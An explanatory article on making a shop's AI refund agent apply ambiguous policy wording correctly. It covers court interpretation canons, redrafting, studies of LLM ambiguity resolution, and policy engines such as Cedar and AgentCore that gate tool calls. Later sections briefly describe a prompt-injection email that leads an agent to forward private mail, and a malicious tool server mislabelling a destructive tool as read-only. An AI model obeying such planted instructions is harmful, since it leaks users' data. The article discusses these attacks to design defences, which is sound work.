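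Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought the Court had relied too heavily on the canon. One of his counterexamples is a ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet", which has almost the same structure as the shop's "orders and subscriptions bought in the last 30 days". Readers apply the neck length only to giraffes because they know rhinos don't have long necks. Similar knowledge doesn't settle the refund rule, because a customer can buy either an order or a subscription within the last 30 days. The nouns in the refund rule are short and closely related, as in Kagan's film example, so applying the time limit to both seems more natural. But a shop that sells mostly perishable goods would probably mean something different by the rule than one that offers a lifetime guarantee on its products.

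Lawyers sometimes dispute where one item in a list ends. Maine's overtime law exempted several kinds of work with food, ending the list with "packing for shipment or distribution of" the foods. A dairy's delivery drivers distributed milk but did not pack it. They read the phrase as one activity, packing, whether for shipment or for distribution. The dairy read "distribution" as a separate exempt activity. A comma after "shipment" would have supported the dairy.

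In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit found the wording ambiguous and resolved the ambiguity in the drivers' favour (ABA Journal, *Oxford comma issue benefits drivers in overtime case*). Many legal systems similarly interpret an unclear term in a consumer contract against the business that wrote it. If the shop's published terms use the same wording as its refund rule, the customer with the 40-day-old order might have a good claim, whatever the agent decides.

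### "And" and "or" after a negative

A negative in front of a list creates a different scope problem. Suppose a shop tells its agent to accept returns of items that the customer "has not opened and used", and a customer wants to return a kettle they have opened but never used. The agent should accept the kettle if the rule excludes only items that are both opened and used, but refuse it if the rule excludes items that are either opened or used.

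The U.S. Supreme Court had to choose between two such readings in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Some drug offenders can avoid a mandatory minimum sentence if, among other requirements, the defendant "does not have" three things: (A) more than four points for past crimes, (B) a past three-point offence, "and" (C) a past two-point violent offence. Mark Pulsifer had two three-point offences, which made six points, but no two-point violent offence. In logical form, the two sides read the requirement as follows:

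- The government: (not A) and (not B) and (not C).
- Pulsifer: not (A and B and C).

Pulsifer failed the government's test because A and B were true, but passed his own because C was false. The Court adopted the government's reading by six votes to three.

Kagan, who wrote this majority opinion, found both readings grammatical. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination, but someone who is "not free on Saturday and Sunday" is normally busy on both days. Replacing "and" with "or" would not have settled the matter. A chef who buys broccoli if the supplier "does not have spinach, eggplant, or cauliflower" probably buys it only when all three are missing. But a chef who places an order if the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread" would do so as soon as one ran out.

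The Court rejected Pulsifer's reading mainly because it made condition A redundant. Anyone with a three-point offence and a two-point offence has at least five points, so A would follow automatically from B and C. The Court thought it unlikely that Congress had included a condition that did nothing. The government's reading also led to harsher treatment for people with worse criminal records, while Pulsifer's could help someone with several violent three-point offences but no two-point offence.

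### Do canons decide anything?

In 1950 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that canons can't explain how judges reach their decisions because there is an opposing canon on almost every point. He listed 28 pairs, each with a "thrust" and a "parry". In one pair, the thrust is that qualifying words refer to the nearest antecedent, and the parry is that they don't when the evident meaning requires a different reading. A judge could decide a case for other reasons and then cite whichever canon supported the result.

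Scalia replied in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that a canon is only one indication of meaning, which stronger indications can outweigh, and that most of the parries are reminders of this rather than opposing canons. This answers the pair about antecedents well, but it is less convincing about the last-antecedent rule and the series-qualifier canon, which give a judge opposite readings of the same list.

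Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner named the series-qualifier canon in a 2012 book. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, Garner recalls that critics accused them of making it up. He replies that the principle had always existed without a name, and that they stated it because courts were misapplying the last-antecedent rule. When the canon came before the Court in the Facebook case, Garner represented Duguid and had to argue against applying it. Crews (2021) concludes in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon* that Alito was right to doubt the canon's force.

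Kagan's dissent in *Lockhart* offers a way to reconcile the two canons. Under its test, a qualifier applies to every item if the list is parallel and the qualifier makes sense with each one. Otherwise, it applies only to the last item. The condition in the refund rule would therefore apply to both items. But six justices in the same case applied the qualifier only to the last item of a parallel list, so the test does not reliably predict what a court will do.

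The canons are therefore more useful for finding possible readings than for choosing between them. A court can settle the meaning of a phrase for later cases because lower courts follow its decision, but a model working from prose has to interpret the phrase again in each conversation. The shop could add an instruction to apply every time limit to all the items before it, but this might produce the wrong result in another rule. If the shop already knows which reading it wants, it can rewrite the refund rule instead.

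### Writing the ambiguity out

A contract drafter who discusses *Lockhart* in Adams Drafting's *Another Syntactic-Ambiguity Cautionary Tale* has little interest in which side was right, because the aim is to keep such phrases out of contracts altogether. Drafters have given advice on how to do this since at least the 1840s, when the English barrister George Coode divided a legal sentence into four parts. One of Coode's examples concerns Quakers, who objected to paying for the upkeep of the established church:

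| Part | Coode's example | The refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Case: the circumstances in which the rule operates | Where a Quaker refuses to pay church rates | When a customer asks for a refund |
| Condition: what else must be true first | if a churchwarden complains | if the purchase is recent enough and the customer is not abusive |
| Subject: the person with the power or duty | a justice of the peace | the agent |
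| Action: what that person may or must do | may summon the Quaker | may issue the refund |

In the rest of this discussion, "condition" means Coode's case and condition together. Separating the two is useful because writers tend to leave out the case, and readers then have to guess when the rule is relevant.

The US National Archives' *Drafting Legal Documents* advises officials who write federal regulations to state only one thing in each sentence, use the same word for the same thing throughout, and put multiple conditions in a list. The EU institutions' *Joint Practical Guide* advises drafters to make clear whether an adjective applies to one noun or several. A writer can also define a term once instead of repeating a long description.

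If the shop wants the both-items reading, it could rewrite its rule like this:

> "Purchase" means an order or a subscription. The purchase date of a subscription is the date of the customer's latest payment.
>
> 1. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent may refund a purchase if:
>    - (a) the purchase date is no more than 30 days before the request; and
>    - (b) the customer is not abusive.
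> 2. The agent must refuse any refund that rule 1 does not permit.

For the subscriptions-only reading, the definitions and rule 2 could stay the same, and rule 1 would become:

> 1. When a customer who is not abusive asks for a refund, the agent may refund:
>    - (a) an order, regardless of when it was purchased; or
>    - (b) a subscription purchased no more than 30 days before the request.

The position of the time limit now determines its scope. In the first version it applies to "purchase", which includes both items. In the second it is inside item (b), so it can't apply to orders. Brackets could show the same difference in a single line, as in "(orders and subscriptions) bought in the last 30 days" or "orders and (subscriptions bought in the last 30 days)".

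Redrafting the rule also exposed two questions it had left open. A customer may have subscribed two years ago and made the latest monthly payment last week, so the shop has to decide which date counts. It also has to decide whether the 30 days end when the customer asks for a refund or when the agent issues it.

A list can still be ambiguous. The law in *Pulsifer* had lettered items on separate lines, and the dispute arose because "does not have" came before all of them. A drafter can avoid this by writing "has none of the following" or "does not have all of the following". In the shop's new rule, "not" appears inside the item about abuse and affects nothing else.

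A layout that is clearer to people may not make a model more accurate. The trees that Chen and colleagues tested helped one model but hurt another. The rewritten rule still helps the shop's staff, who can now agree on the right answer for the 40-day-old order and check whether the agent gives it.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

The new wording fixes the time limit but does little to clarify "abusive". The time limit was ambiguous, meaning it had two readings, and the shop could write out both and choose one. "Abusive" is vague, so people who agree on its general meaning may still disagree about borderline cases. Putting brackets around the word or moving it to a separate line does not help anyone decide whether one insult about a missing parcel counts as abusive.

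A word can be both ambiguous and vague. An "abusive" customer might be one who insults the staff or one who exploits the returns policy, like the polite customer who sends back worn coats. The shop can remove this ambiguity by defining an abusive customer as one who threatens or insults its staff. That definition excludes the customer with the worn coats, but it is still vague, because someone has to decide whether a sarcastic remark is an insult.

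If a company's staff disagree about a case, the company can check whether the rule is ambiguous or vague before changing it. Each person writes down what they think the rule means. If the versions differ, the rule is ambiguous, and the company can choose one of them. If the versions are the same and the staff still disagree, the rule is vague, and new punctuation will not help.

### How models resolve ambiguous sentences

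Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models*, gave five models ambiguous sentences such as "The relative of the actor who drank hated the cameraman" and asked which person "who drank" described. In English, the models chose the nearer noun (here, the actor) in between 72% and 99% of their answers. English speakers also tend to choose the nearer noun, and the last-antecedent rule would favour the same choice.

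The results varied more in other languages. In Spanish, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the more distant noun 88% of the time and GPT-4o only 22%. In Korean, where people tend to choose the more distant noun, all five models usually chose the nearer one. A company that translates its policy or switches models could get a different reading without changing any rule.

These figures do not show that a model would apply the shop's time limit only to subscriptions. Lee and colleagues asked the models to name one person, so "both" was not an available answer, but a time limit can easily apply to both items in a list. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The shop would learn more by testing its own agent on a refund request for a 40-day-old order, first with the original rule and then with the two nouns swapped. An agent that followed the last-antecedent rule would allow the refund under the original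 wording and refuse it under "subscriptions and orders bought in the last 30 days."

Quantifiers, words such as "every" and "a", can also create two readings. "A manager must approve every refund over $500" could mean that one particular manager must approve them all, or that each refund needs approval from some manager. Linguists call the first the surface reading, because it follows the order of the words, and the second the inverse reading.

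Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared seven models with people on sentences of this type. They put each sentence after a story that fitted one reading or the other, and measured the probability each model gave it. In English, six of the seven models significantly favoured the surface reading of sentences like "Every child climbed a tree", in which each child climbs a different tree, and people prefer that reading too. With "A child climbed every tree", people still preferred the surface reading, but the four models that showed a clear preference favoured the inverse one.

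All seven models were small and old, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show what a current agent would do. But it is a reason not to assume that a model will interpret an ambiguous sentence as a person would, even if it has done so with a similar one. The shop can avoid the ambiguity by writing "Each refund over $500 needs the approval of at least one manager; different managers may approve different refunds."

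### Measuring disagreement about a rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether canons and redrafting could make models more consistent. The researchers adapted 56 rules from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They then asked five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, whether chatbot responses from real conversations with users complied with each rule.

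They measured disagreement with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If *p* is the share of judges who give a particular answer, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the answers. When four of five judges answer yes and one answers no, this gives −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72. The possible values for five judges are:

| Split between the judges | Entropy |
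|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 |

For each rule, the researchers averaged the entropy over many conversations. They first tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, then tested the five that caused the most disagreement on the full set of 5,000.

On 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. On a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed more than 85% of the time. These rates make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a single dissenting model counts as a disagreement. If five models each departed from a shared answer 13% of the time, independently, they would disagree in about half of all cases. Still, a company that switched between these models would see some of its rules applied differently.

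He and colleagues also asked the models to apply each rule narrowly, by its text, and then broadly, by its purpose. Where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one matched the model's verdict without either instruction. All five models favoured the broad reading on average, although most read a few rules narrowly, including one against offending non-Western cultures. An agent that read "abusive" broadly might refuse refunds to customers the shop meant to refund.

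For the five most disputed rules, the researchers then told the models which of 12 interpretive strategies to use. Ten came from individual canons, and the other two were the narrow and broad approaches. The models generally disagreed less when given a strategy, but the right strategy depended on the rule. Nearly all the strategies helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, while only one resolved more disagreements than it caused for the rule about humanity's benefit. So a shop can't expect to fix a whole policy by adding one canon to the system prompt.

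Rewriting the rules had a larger effect, though He and colleagues tested it differently. They used a single judge model, which applied each rule under all 12 strategies, and measured how much its verdicts varied. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for versions that reduced the variation without changing the meaning too much. Average entropy fell sharply for all five rules in this test:

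| Original requirement | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

(The table shortens the wording of the rules.)

The rule about torture shows how a revision can achieve this. The original rule has no case, in Coode's terms, and most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with torture. A strict judge might decide that a cake recipe breaks the rule because it doesn't oppose torture, while another judge might decide that the rule is irrelevant. Under the revised version, both judges can approve the recipe because it doesn't promote torture. But the chatbot no longer has a duty to object when a user praises torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed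 the chosen revisions did not think the meaning had changed substantially, though a company that cared about that duty would probably disagree.

Most of these rules are vague statements of values, so the study gives little direct evidence about time limits and lists. Its measure also can't detect a mistake that all the judges share. If the shop wanted the both-items reading but accidentally adopted the subscriptions-only redraft, five models might all allow a refund on the 40-day-old order, and the entropy would be zero. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intentions. To check that, the shop would have to decide some sample cases itself and compare its answers with the models' answers.

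## How a policy engine evaluates a condition

Once the shop has chosen the both-items reading, a program such as a policy engine can apply the 30-day limit without the model. Companies used policy engines before AI agents existed, mainly to control which employees and programs could access which data. Policy engines can decide in the same way whether an agent may issue a refund.

### Attributes and the path of a request

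Attribute-based access control decides who may do what by applying general rules about attributes, which earlier sections called fields. The rules can refer to attributes of the user, the action, the resource (the thing the action affects) and the situation, such as the current date. A rule that purchases are refundable for 30 days covers every purchase, including future ones. If the shop instead kept a list of who may do what, it would need a new entry for every purchase.

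OASIS, a standards body, published version 3.0 of XACML, an access control language based on the XML format, in 2013. The draft of its successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), drops the dependence on XML but divides the work in the same way. For a refund, a request would take this path:

1. The agent calls the refund tool, and the gate holds the call. OASIS's term for the gate is the policy enforcement point.
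2. A context handler gathers the fields that the rules need. Some come with the call and others from "policy information points", such as the shop's order database.
3. The policy engine, or policy decision point, evaluates the rules against those fields and returns a decision.
4. The gate runs the call or blocks it.

Because the rules are separate from the agent and the tool, the shop can change the time limit from 30 days to 14 without changing the code of either.

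Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine for many kinds of structured data, including requests to web services and configuration files. Its language, Rego, grew out of Datalog, which Palumbo and colleagues used for their agent policies. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, is designed only to decide whether to allow a request. It has no loops and can't read files or contact other systems, so every evaluation finishes.

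### The refund rule in Cedar

A Cedar rule (a "policy" in Cedar's documentation) has an effect, either `permit` or `forbid`, and a scope, which defines the users, actions and resources it covers. It can also have conditions after the words `when` or `unless`. Cedar calls the user the "principal", which for the shop is the customer the agent is serving.

The shop first writes a schema, which lists the fields and their types:

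```
entity Customer;
entity Purchase = {
  item_type: String,
  purchase_date: datetime
};
action issue_refund appliesTo {
  principal: Customer,
  resource: Purchase,
  context: { current_date: datetime }
};
```

It can then write the rule:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Purchase
)
when {
  (resource.item_type == "order" ||
   resource.item_type == "subscription") &&
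  context.current_date <=
    resource.purchase_date.offset(duration("30d"))
};
```

The symbol `||` means "or", `&&` means "and", and `offset` adds 30 days to the purchase date. The rule leaves out the condition about abusive customers, which the model still has to judge before it calls the tool.

Suppose two customers ask for refunds on 5 December, one for the order from 26 October and the other for an order from 25 November. The engine evaluates the requests like this:

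| Step | Order from 26 October | Order from 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Do the principal, action and resource match? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the item an order or a subscription? | True | True |
| Purchase date plus 30 days | 25 November | 25 December |
| Is 5 December on or before that date? | False | True |
| Does the rule permit the refund? | No | Yes |
| Decision | Deny | Allow |

The brackets around the two item types are needed because Cedar applies "and" before "or". Without them, the time limit would cover only subscriptions, and the shop would have adopted the subscriptions-only reading by accident. While lawyers could argue about the scope of the same words in a contract, Cedar's grammar gives the expression one meaning every time, though that meaning may surprise the person who wrote it. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about mistakes in Cedar rules, gives the example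 of a rule meant to let owners open their files unless the files are restricted. The rule is missing a pair of brackets, so owners can open restricted files too.

The shop also has to decide what counts as a day. Cedar's `datetime` type can include the time of day. If a customer buys something at 3 p.m. on 5 November and asks for a refund at 4 p.m. on 5 December, the request is an hour late if the system supplies exact times, but in time if it supplies only dates. The redrafted prose rule's limit of "no more than 30 days before the request" left this question open.

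### Default deny and forbid rules

Cedar denied the refund on the 40-day-old order even though no rule mentions old orders, because it denies any request that no rule permits. This behavior is called default deny. The shop therefore doesn't need to translate the second rule of its redraft, which was to refuse any other refund. Default deny also limits the harm from forgotten rules. If the shop adds a tool for sending gift cards and writes no rule for it, the agent can't use the tool.

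The shop can also write explicit prohibitions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A $50 refund on a 100-day-old order matches both rules, and Cedar denies it because one matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, whichever is written first.

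This helps when several people write rules. A fraud team that adds a prohibition can be sure that no permission will override it, even one added later. But it makes exceptions harder to add. To let managers approve refunds on 100-day-old orders, the shop would have to add an `unless` clause to the prohibition, because a new `permit` rule would have no effect. The 30-day rule, however, only grants permission, so a second `permit` rule could allow some older refunds. XACML lets the author choose whether denials override permissions, permissions override denials, or the first applicable rule is used.

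AWS has proved that Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, that a prohibition overrides any permission, and that the order of the rules does not affect the result. The proofs apply to a model of the engine written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Companies run a separate program written in Rust, and Cedar's developers use automatic tests to check that it behaves like the model.

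### When a field is missing

Suppose the shop's staff mark customers who have threatened them, and the shop wants the gate to block refunds to those customers. It could forbid a refund if the customer is flagged:

```
forbid (
  principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource
)
when { principal.flagged };
```

Or it could add `principal.cleared` to the conditions of the `permit` rule, so that a refund requires a positive record that staff have no objection. The two designs give different results only when a customer has no value for the field, perhaps because the account is older than the field.

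A Cedar rule that reads a missing field causes an error, and the engine ignores that rule when it makes its decision. If it ignores the `forbid` rule, the 30-day rule still permits the refund, so the gate lets it through. If it ignores the `permit` rule, default deny blocks the refund.

One Cloud Please shows how easily this can happen. One rule permits all connections, and another forbids connections to an administrators' address unless a field named `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application supplies this field for connections from the administrators' network, but omits it for all others instead of setting it to false. The prohibition therefore fails for exactly the connections it should stop. Cedar returns "allow", along with an error message that the application may never check.

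Open Policy Agent treats the missing value differently, but the result can be the same. According to its *Policy Language*, an expression that refers to a missing value is "undefined", which is neither true nor false. Suppose a Rego author writes a `deny` rule for flagged customers and permits recent refunds if `not deny` holds. If the flag is missing, `deny` is undefined, so `not deny` is true and the policy permits the refund. A permission that depends on `not input.flagged` also succeeds when the flag is missing, but one that depends on `input.flagged != true` fails because that condition is undefined, even though most people would read both conditions as "the customer is not flagged".

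When one of Rego's built-in functions fails, such as one that decodes a login token, the result is also undefined unless the company turns on a strict setting that halts the evaluation. The line `default allow := false` makes the result false when no rule for `allow` succeeds. It blocks a refund when the `cleared` field is missing, but it doesn't block one when the flag is missing, because the rule for `allow` still succeeds.

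In XACML, the author can specify whether a field must be present. By default it need not be, and a simple comparison with a missing field counts as false, so a rule that denies refunds to flagged customers does not apply when the flag is missing. If the author sets `MustBePresent` to true, the rule returns "Indeterminate" instead. When denials take priority and another rule permits the refund, the overall result is also "Indeterminate". A "deny-biased" gate then blocks the refund because it allows only what is clearly permitted, while a "permit-biased" gate allows it because it blocks only what is clearly denied.

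The table compares the systems when the relevant field is missing, the purchase is recent, and the 30-day rule would otherwise permit the refund:

| System | Forbid if flagged | Permit only if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Allow | Deny |
| Open Policy Agent, with `default allow := false` | Allow | Deny |
| XACML, default setting and deny-biased gate | Allow | Deny |
| XACML, `MustBePresent` and deny-biased gate | Deny | Deny |

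OASIS warns about rules that depend on something not being true, such as one that permits access unless a person is a credit risk. The server that holds the credit record may be unavailable, or the person may be able to withhold the record through privacy settings.

Cedar has a test for missing fields, `has`, but the obvious way to use it does not solve the shop's problem. The author might change the condition of the `forbid` rule to this:

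```
when { principal has flagged && principal.flagged }
```

If the flag is missing, the condition is now false, so the prohibition does not apply and the refund still goes through. The change has only removed the error message that could have alerted someone. To block the refund, the author has to forbid it unless the record shows that the customer is not flagged:

```
unless { principal has flagged && !principal.flagged }
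```

(The exclamation mark means "not".)

The drawback of the stricter rule is that if the system that stores the flags fails, the gate will refuse every refund until someone repairs that system. XACML allows a less drastic response, in which the engine returns the name of the missing field, and the gate looks up its value and submits the request again. A company with an agent could do the same, or pass the customer to a member of staff.

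### Checks before a rule takes effect

Cedar's validator checks each rule against the schema before the company uses the rule. It detects misspelled field names, actions that don't fit the resource, and type errors such as adding a number to a date. It also reports any rule that reads a field the schema marks as optional without first using `has`, so it would have caught the original `forbid` rule for flagged customers, but not the faulty repair.

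Some of these mistakes are hard to find by testing. One Cloud Please describes a rule that lets people log in if they use the primary site or have a special emergency account. Whoever wrote the rule misspelled the name of the emergency field. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half of an "or" when the first half is true, so the rule works while people use the primary site. It fails only when they need the emergency account. The validator finds the mistake immediately.

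Validation rules out this kind of error only for requests that match the schema, so a request that is missing a required field can still cause one. Validation also doesn't check whether values make sense. If the author of the refund rule typed "oder" instead of "order", the validator would accept it as ordinary text, and the gate would refuse every refund on an order.

A second kind of check examines what the rules do. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, a program translates the rules into formulas for an SMT solver, a tool that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. The translation is "sound, complete, and decidable": its results match the behaviour of the rules, and the solver can in principle always reach an answer. Testing covers only the cases that someone thought to try, while the solver covers every possible request. AWS gives examples of several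 questions that this analysis can answer:

| Question | What the solver looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rule ever apply? | A request that meets its conditions | None exists if the customer's tier must be both "Gold" and "Platinum" |
| Does the rule always apply? | A request that fails its conditions | None exists if the quantity may be at least 100 or below 100 |
| Does a prohibition cancel a permission? | A request that the permission covers and the prohibition does not | None exists if one rule permits Gold customers' refunds below $100 and another forbids those below $500 |
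| Does a change allow more requests? | A request that only the new version allows | A bulk discount on 73 limited-edition items, after someone narrows an exception |

The last question is useful for ambiguous rules. If the shop compared the both-items and subscriptions-only versions of its refund rule, the analysis would show that the subscriptions-only version is more permissive. The only extra requests it allows are for orders more than 30 days old.

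AWS's analysis also looks for redundant rules, such as one that permits refunds within 14 days when another permits them within 30. In *Pulsifer*, the Supreme Court treated a redundant condition as evidence that a reading was wrong. A redundant rule can similarly be a sign that its author meant something else, though the analysis can't determine what.

It also can't find a requirement that the author forgot. The Cedar refund rule above never checks that the customer asking for the refund made the purchase, so any customer could get a refund for somebody else's recent order. The validator would accept the rule because its fields and types are correct, and the analysis would find no contradiction because the rule permits some requests and not others. The prose rule didn't mention the buyer either, but a member of staff would have assumed that only the buyer could get a refund. To fix the rule,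 the shop would add a `buyer` field to each purchase and require `resource.buyer == principal`.

### Cedar rules for agents

AgentCore Policy, which AWS made generally available in March 2026, uses Cedar rules to control an agent's tool calls. Once a company connects a policy engine to the gateway that handles those calls, the engine denies calls to every tool by default. When the agent asks for the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny, so the model doesn't see them.

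The shop can write rules only about fields the engine supports. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can use the user's identity, the gateway, the tool's name and the arguments in the tool call. If the user logs in with OAuth, a common login standard, the rule can also use details from the login token, such as a role. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that rules can use scores from a guardrail, such as a score for signs of an attack on the model.

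AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether rules can use dates. *Schema constraints* states that ordinary rules can use only the arguments from the request's context, and it lists text, whole numbers, decimals and true/false values as types, but not dates. Yet the AWS post with the 90-day prohibition treats an argument as a date and compares it with the current time. AWS's *Temporal policies* also mentions rules that use the current time. The shop would need to test whether its gateway accepts a 30-day rule before relying on one.

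A bigger problem is that the model writes the arguments. The gateway can trust a customer tier from the login token because the model can't change it, but the model supplies the purchase date in the refund call. If the model wrote 26 November instead of 26 October, the engine would still apply the rule as written, but to the wrong date.

AgentCore partly solved this problem in 2026 by also accepting rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. Dogwood conditions can refer to earlier events in the same session, whereas ordinary Cedar conditions can refer only to the current request. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may transfer money only to an account it looked up within the past hour. The rule compares the account number in the transfer request with the one the lookup tool returned, so the agent can't send money to an account number it made up. The shop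 could likewise permit a refund only if an earlier lookup returned the same order number and purchase date that the model wrote in its refund call.

Conditions can also require an approval, count earlier calls or add up amounts. But each condition can cover at most the last 24 hours of a single session, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. A limit of three refunds per session therefore resets whenever the caller opens a new session, and AWS warns against relying on such limits for security. A shop that allows each customer one goodwill refund needs to note the refund in the customer's record.

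The timing of events can also cause mistakes. AgentCore records a request when the agent makes an authorised call and a response when the tool finishes successfully. One of AWS's examples forbids a transfer if another finished within the past minute. If the rule referred to requests instead of responses, the engine would count each transfer as its own predecessor and forbid them all. Even the correct version may fail when an agent makes several calls at once, which InfoQ (2026) points out agents often do. Two simultaneous transfers could both go through because neither has finished when the engine checks the other.

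InfoQ also reports that Cedar's automatic analysis does not work on rule sets with conditions on past events. AWS therefore developed Dogwood as a separate language. A company that adds such conditions has to rely more on testing, even though the order and timing of calls give it many more cases to test.

Rules about past events have the same weakness as rules about missing fields. Suppose the shop has a tool that checks whether a customer is flagged, and a rule that forbids refunds after a check finds a flag. An agent that never runs the check can still issue the refund, because the session contains no check that found a flag. If the rule instead permits refunds only after a check clears the customer, an agent that skips the check can't issue one.

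## Where fields come from and how they go wrong

A gate can check a purchase date against the shop's record and catch one that the model made up. But if the record is wrong, the gate will apply a correct rule to the wrong date and give the same wrong answer every time the customer asks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises federal agencies on this problem in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019). The paper warns that a wrong value leads to a wrong decision, whether the value is wrong through "complacency, error, delay, or malice". Its guidance helps establish whether a field's value is accurate and current, and who could have altered it. The shop also needs to ask whether the field measures what the rule is about.

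### Accuracy, currency and tampering

Suppose the shop moved to new order software on 20 November, and the import gave every existing order that day's date. On 5 December, the order from 26 October would appear 15 days old instead of 40, and the gate would allow the refund. Cedar's validator would not report an error, because 20 November is a valid date.

It is possible to trust the source of a value but not the value itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a lender may be sure which agency supplied a credit score and still think the score is wrong. Values can also become inaccurate when they pass between organisations that use different words or scales. One organisation's "Job Lead" may be another's "Task Lead", so a rule written for the first title would miss people with the second.

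An accurate value can go out of date. An order's purchase date never changes, but a customer's account status can. Many systems keep a temporary copy of such fields, called a cache, to avoid querying the database each time. The cache also lets the gate keep working if the database fails, but the gate may act on old information. If the shop allows one goodwill refund per customer and the gate reads a copy from ten minutes ago, a customer who received the refund five minutes ago can get another.

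Tampering matters most when the person who benefits from a decision can change the field it depends on. Hu and colleagues advise that employees should not be able to edit their own security clearance. The shop would break the same principle if its returns form asked customers for the purchase date and replaced the date recorded at the sale with their answers. The guidance recommends logging every change. It also recommends digitally signing values sent between systems so that the recipient can detect any alteration, though a signature can't correct a value that was already wrong when someone signed it.

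### Ranking the sources

Hu and colleagues give examples of low, medium and high confidence in a value. Self-reported information ranks low, an authenticated source ranks in the middle, and the original source of the information ranks high. An agent adds two more sources, the model itself and the documents it reads while working. For most facts about a refund, the shop could rank its sources like this, from most to least reliable:

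| Source | Example | Who could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System of record: the database the shop treats as the authority | Purchase date in the order database | Staff and software that can write to the database |
| Verified credential: a statement from a party that has checked it | Customer tier in a login token | The issuer, or someone who steals the token |
| User's statement | "I bought it about a month ago" | The customer |
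| Agent's own statement | A purchase date the model writes in the refund call | The model, or anyone whose text influenced it |
| Text found in a document | The date on a receipt attached to an email | Anyone who could write or edit the document |

The agent's statement ranks below the customer's because it is usually copied from another source, which the model may have misread. This is one reason to build a gate that ignores the agent's claims, as Yu and colleagues did in *NOMOS*. Text in a document ranks last because the shop often can't tell who wrote it, and because it may contain instructions meant to mislead the model.

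The order depends on the question. A customer knows firsthand why they are returning a coat, so their statement, not a database record, is the original source for that fact. They may still have a reason to lie if the shop pays return postage only for defective items.

A value should also keep its rank when the agent copies it elsewhere. If the agent reads a date on an emailed receipt and saves it in the order database, the next program to read that record will get what appears to be an official purchase date. Hu and colleagues recommend that a provider that has not verified a value itself supply a chain of evidence showing that someone with the authority to verify it has done so.

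### Tools that describe themselves

Some fields describe the agent's tools instead of the customer or the purchase. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, including tools that other companies run. The program that provides the tools is a server, and the application that uses them is a client. A server can attach four true-or-false labels to each tool:

| Label | Meaning if true | Value the client assumes if the label is missing |
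|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed set | True |

A client might run read-only tools automatically and ask the user before running destructive ones. The default values for unlabelled tools are cautious, so a client that follows them treats those tools as risky.

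This caution doesn't help if a server deliberately mislabels a tool. A server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The label is self-reported, and whoever reports it may benefit if the client skips the confirmation. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless the labels come from a trusted server.

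While the protocol's developers were discussing the labels, one of its creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. That depends on how much harm a wrong flag could do. A misleading display name does little harm, but a false "read-only" label can remove the check that would have saved the user's files. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably base rules on their labels. For other servers, the Model Context Protocol post recommends firmer controls, such as limits on the tool's network access.

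Even an accurate label may not measure what a rule is meant to control. A tool that searches a user's email is read-only, but an attacker may have sent the user an email containing instructions for the model. If the agent also has a tool that sends messages, it might follow those instructions and forward the user's private emails to the attacker. A rule that allows all read-only tools would not prevent this, because the danger comes from combining the two tools.

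### Which date does the refund rule need?

The shop's refund rule has a similar problem with dates. The order from 26 October could have three different dates in the shop's database, all of them accurate:

| Event | Date | Age on 5 December | Result under a 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer places the order | 26 October | 40 days | Refuse |
| Shop charges the card on dispatch | 3 November | 32 days | Refuse |
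| Courier delivers the parcel | 10 November | 25 days | Refund |

The rule covers items "bought in the last 30 days", which most naturally refers to the order date. But if the shop wants to give customers 30 days to try a product at home, the delivery date fits better. With the order date, a customer whose parcel takes five weeks to arrive would lose the right to a refund before opening it.

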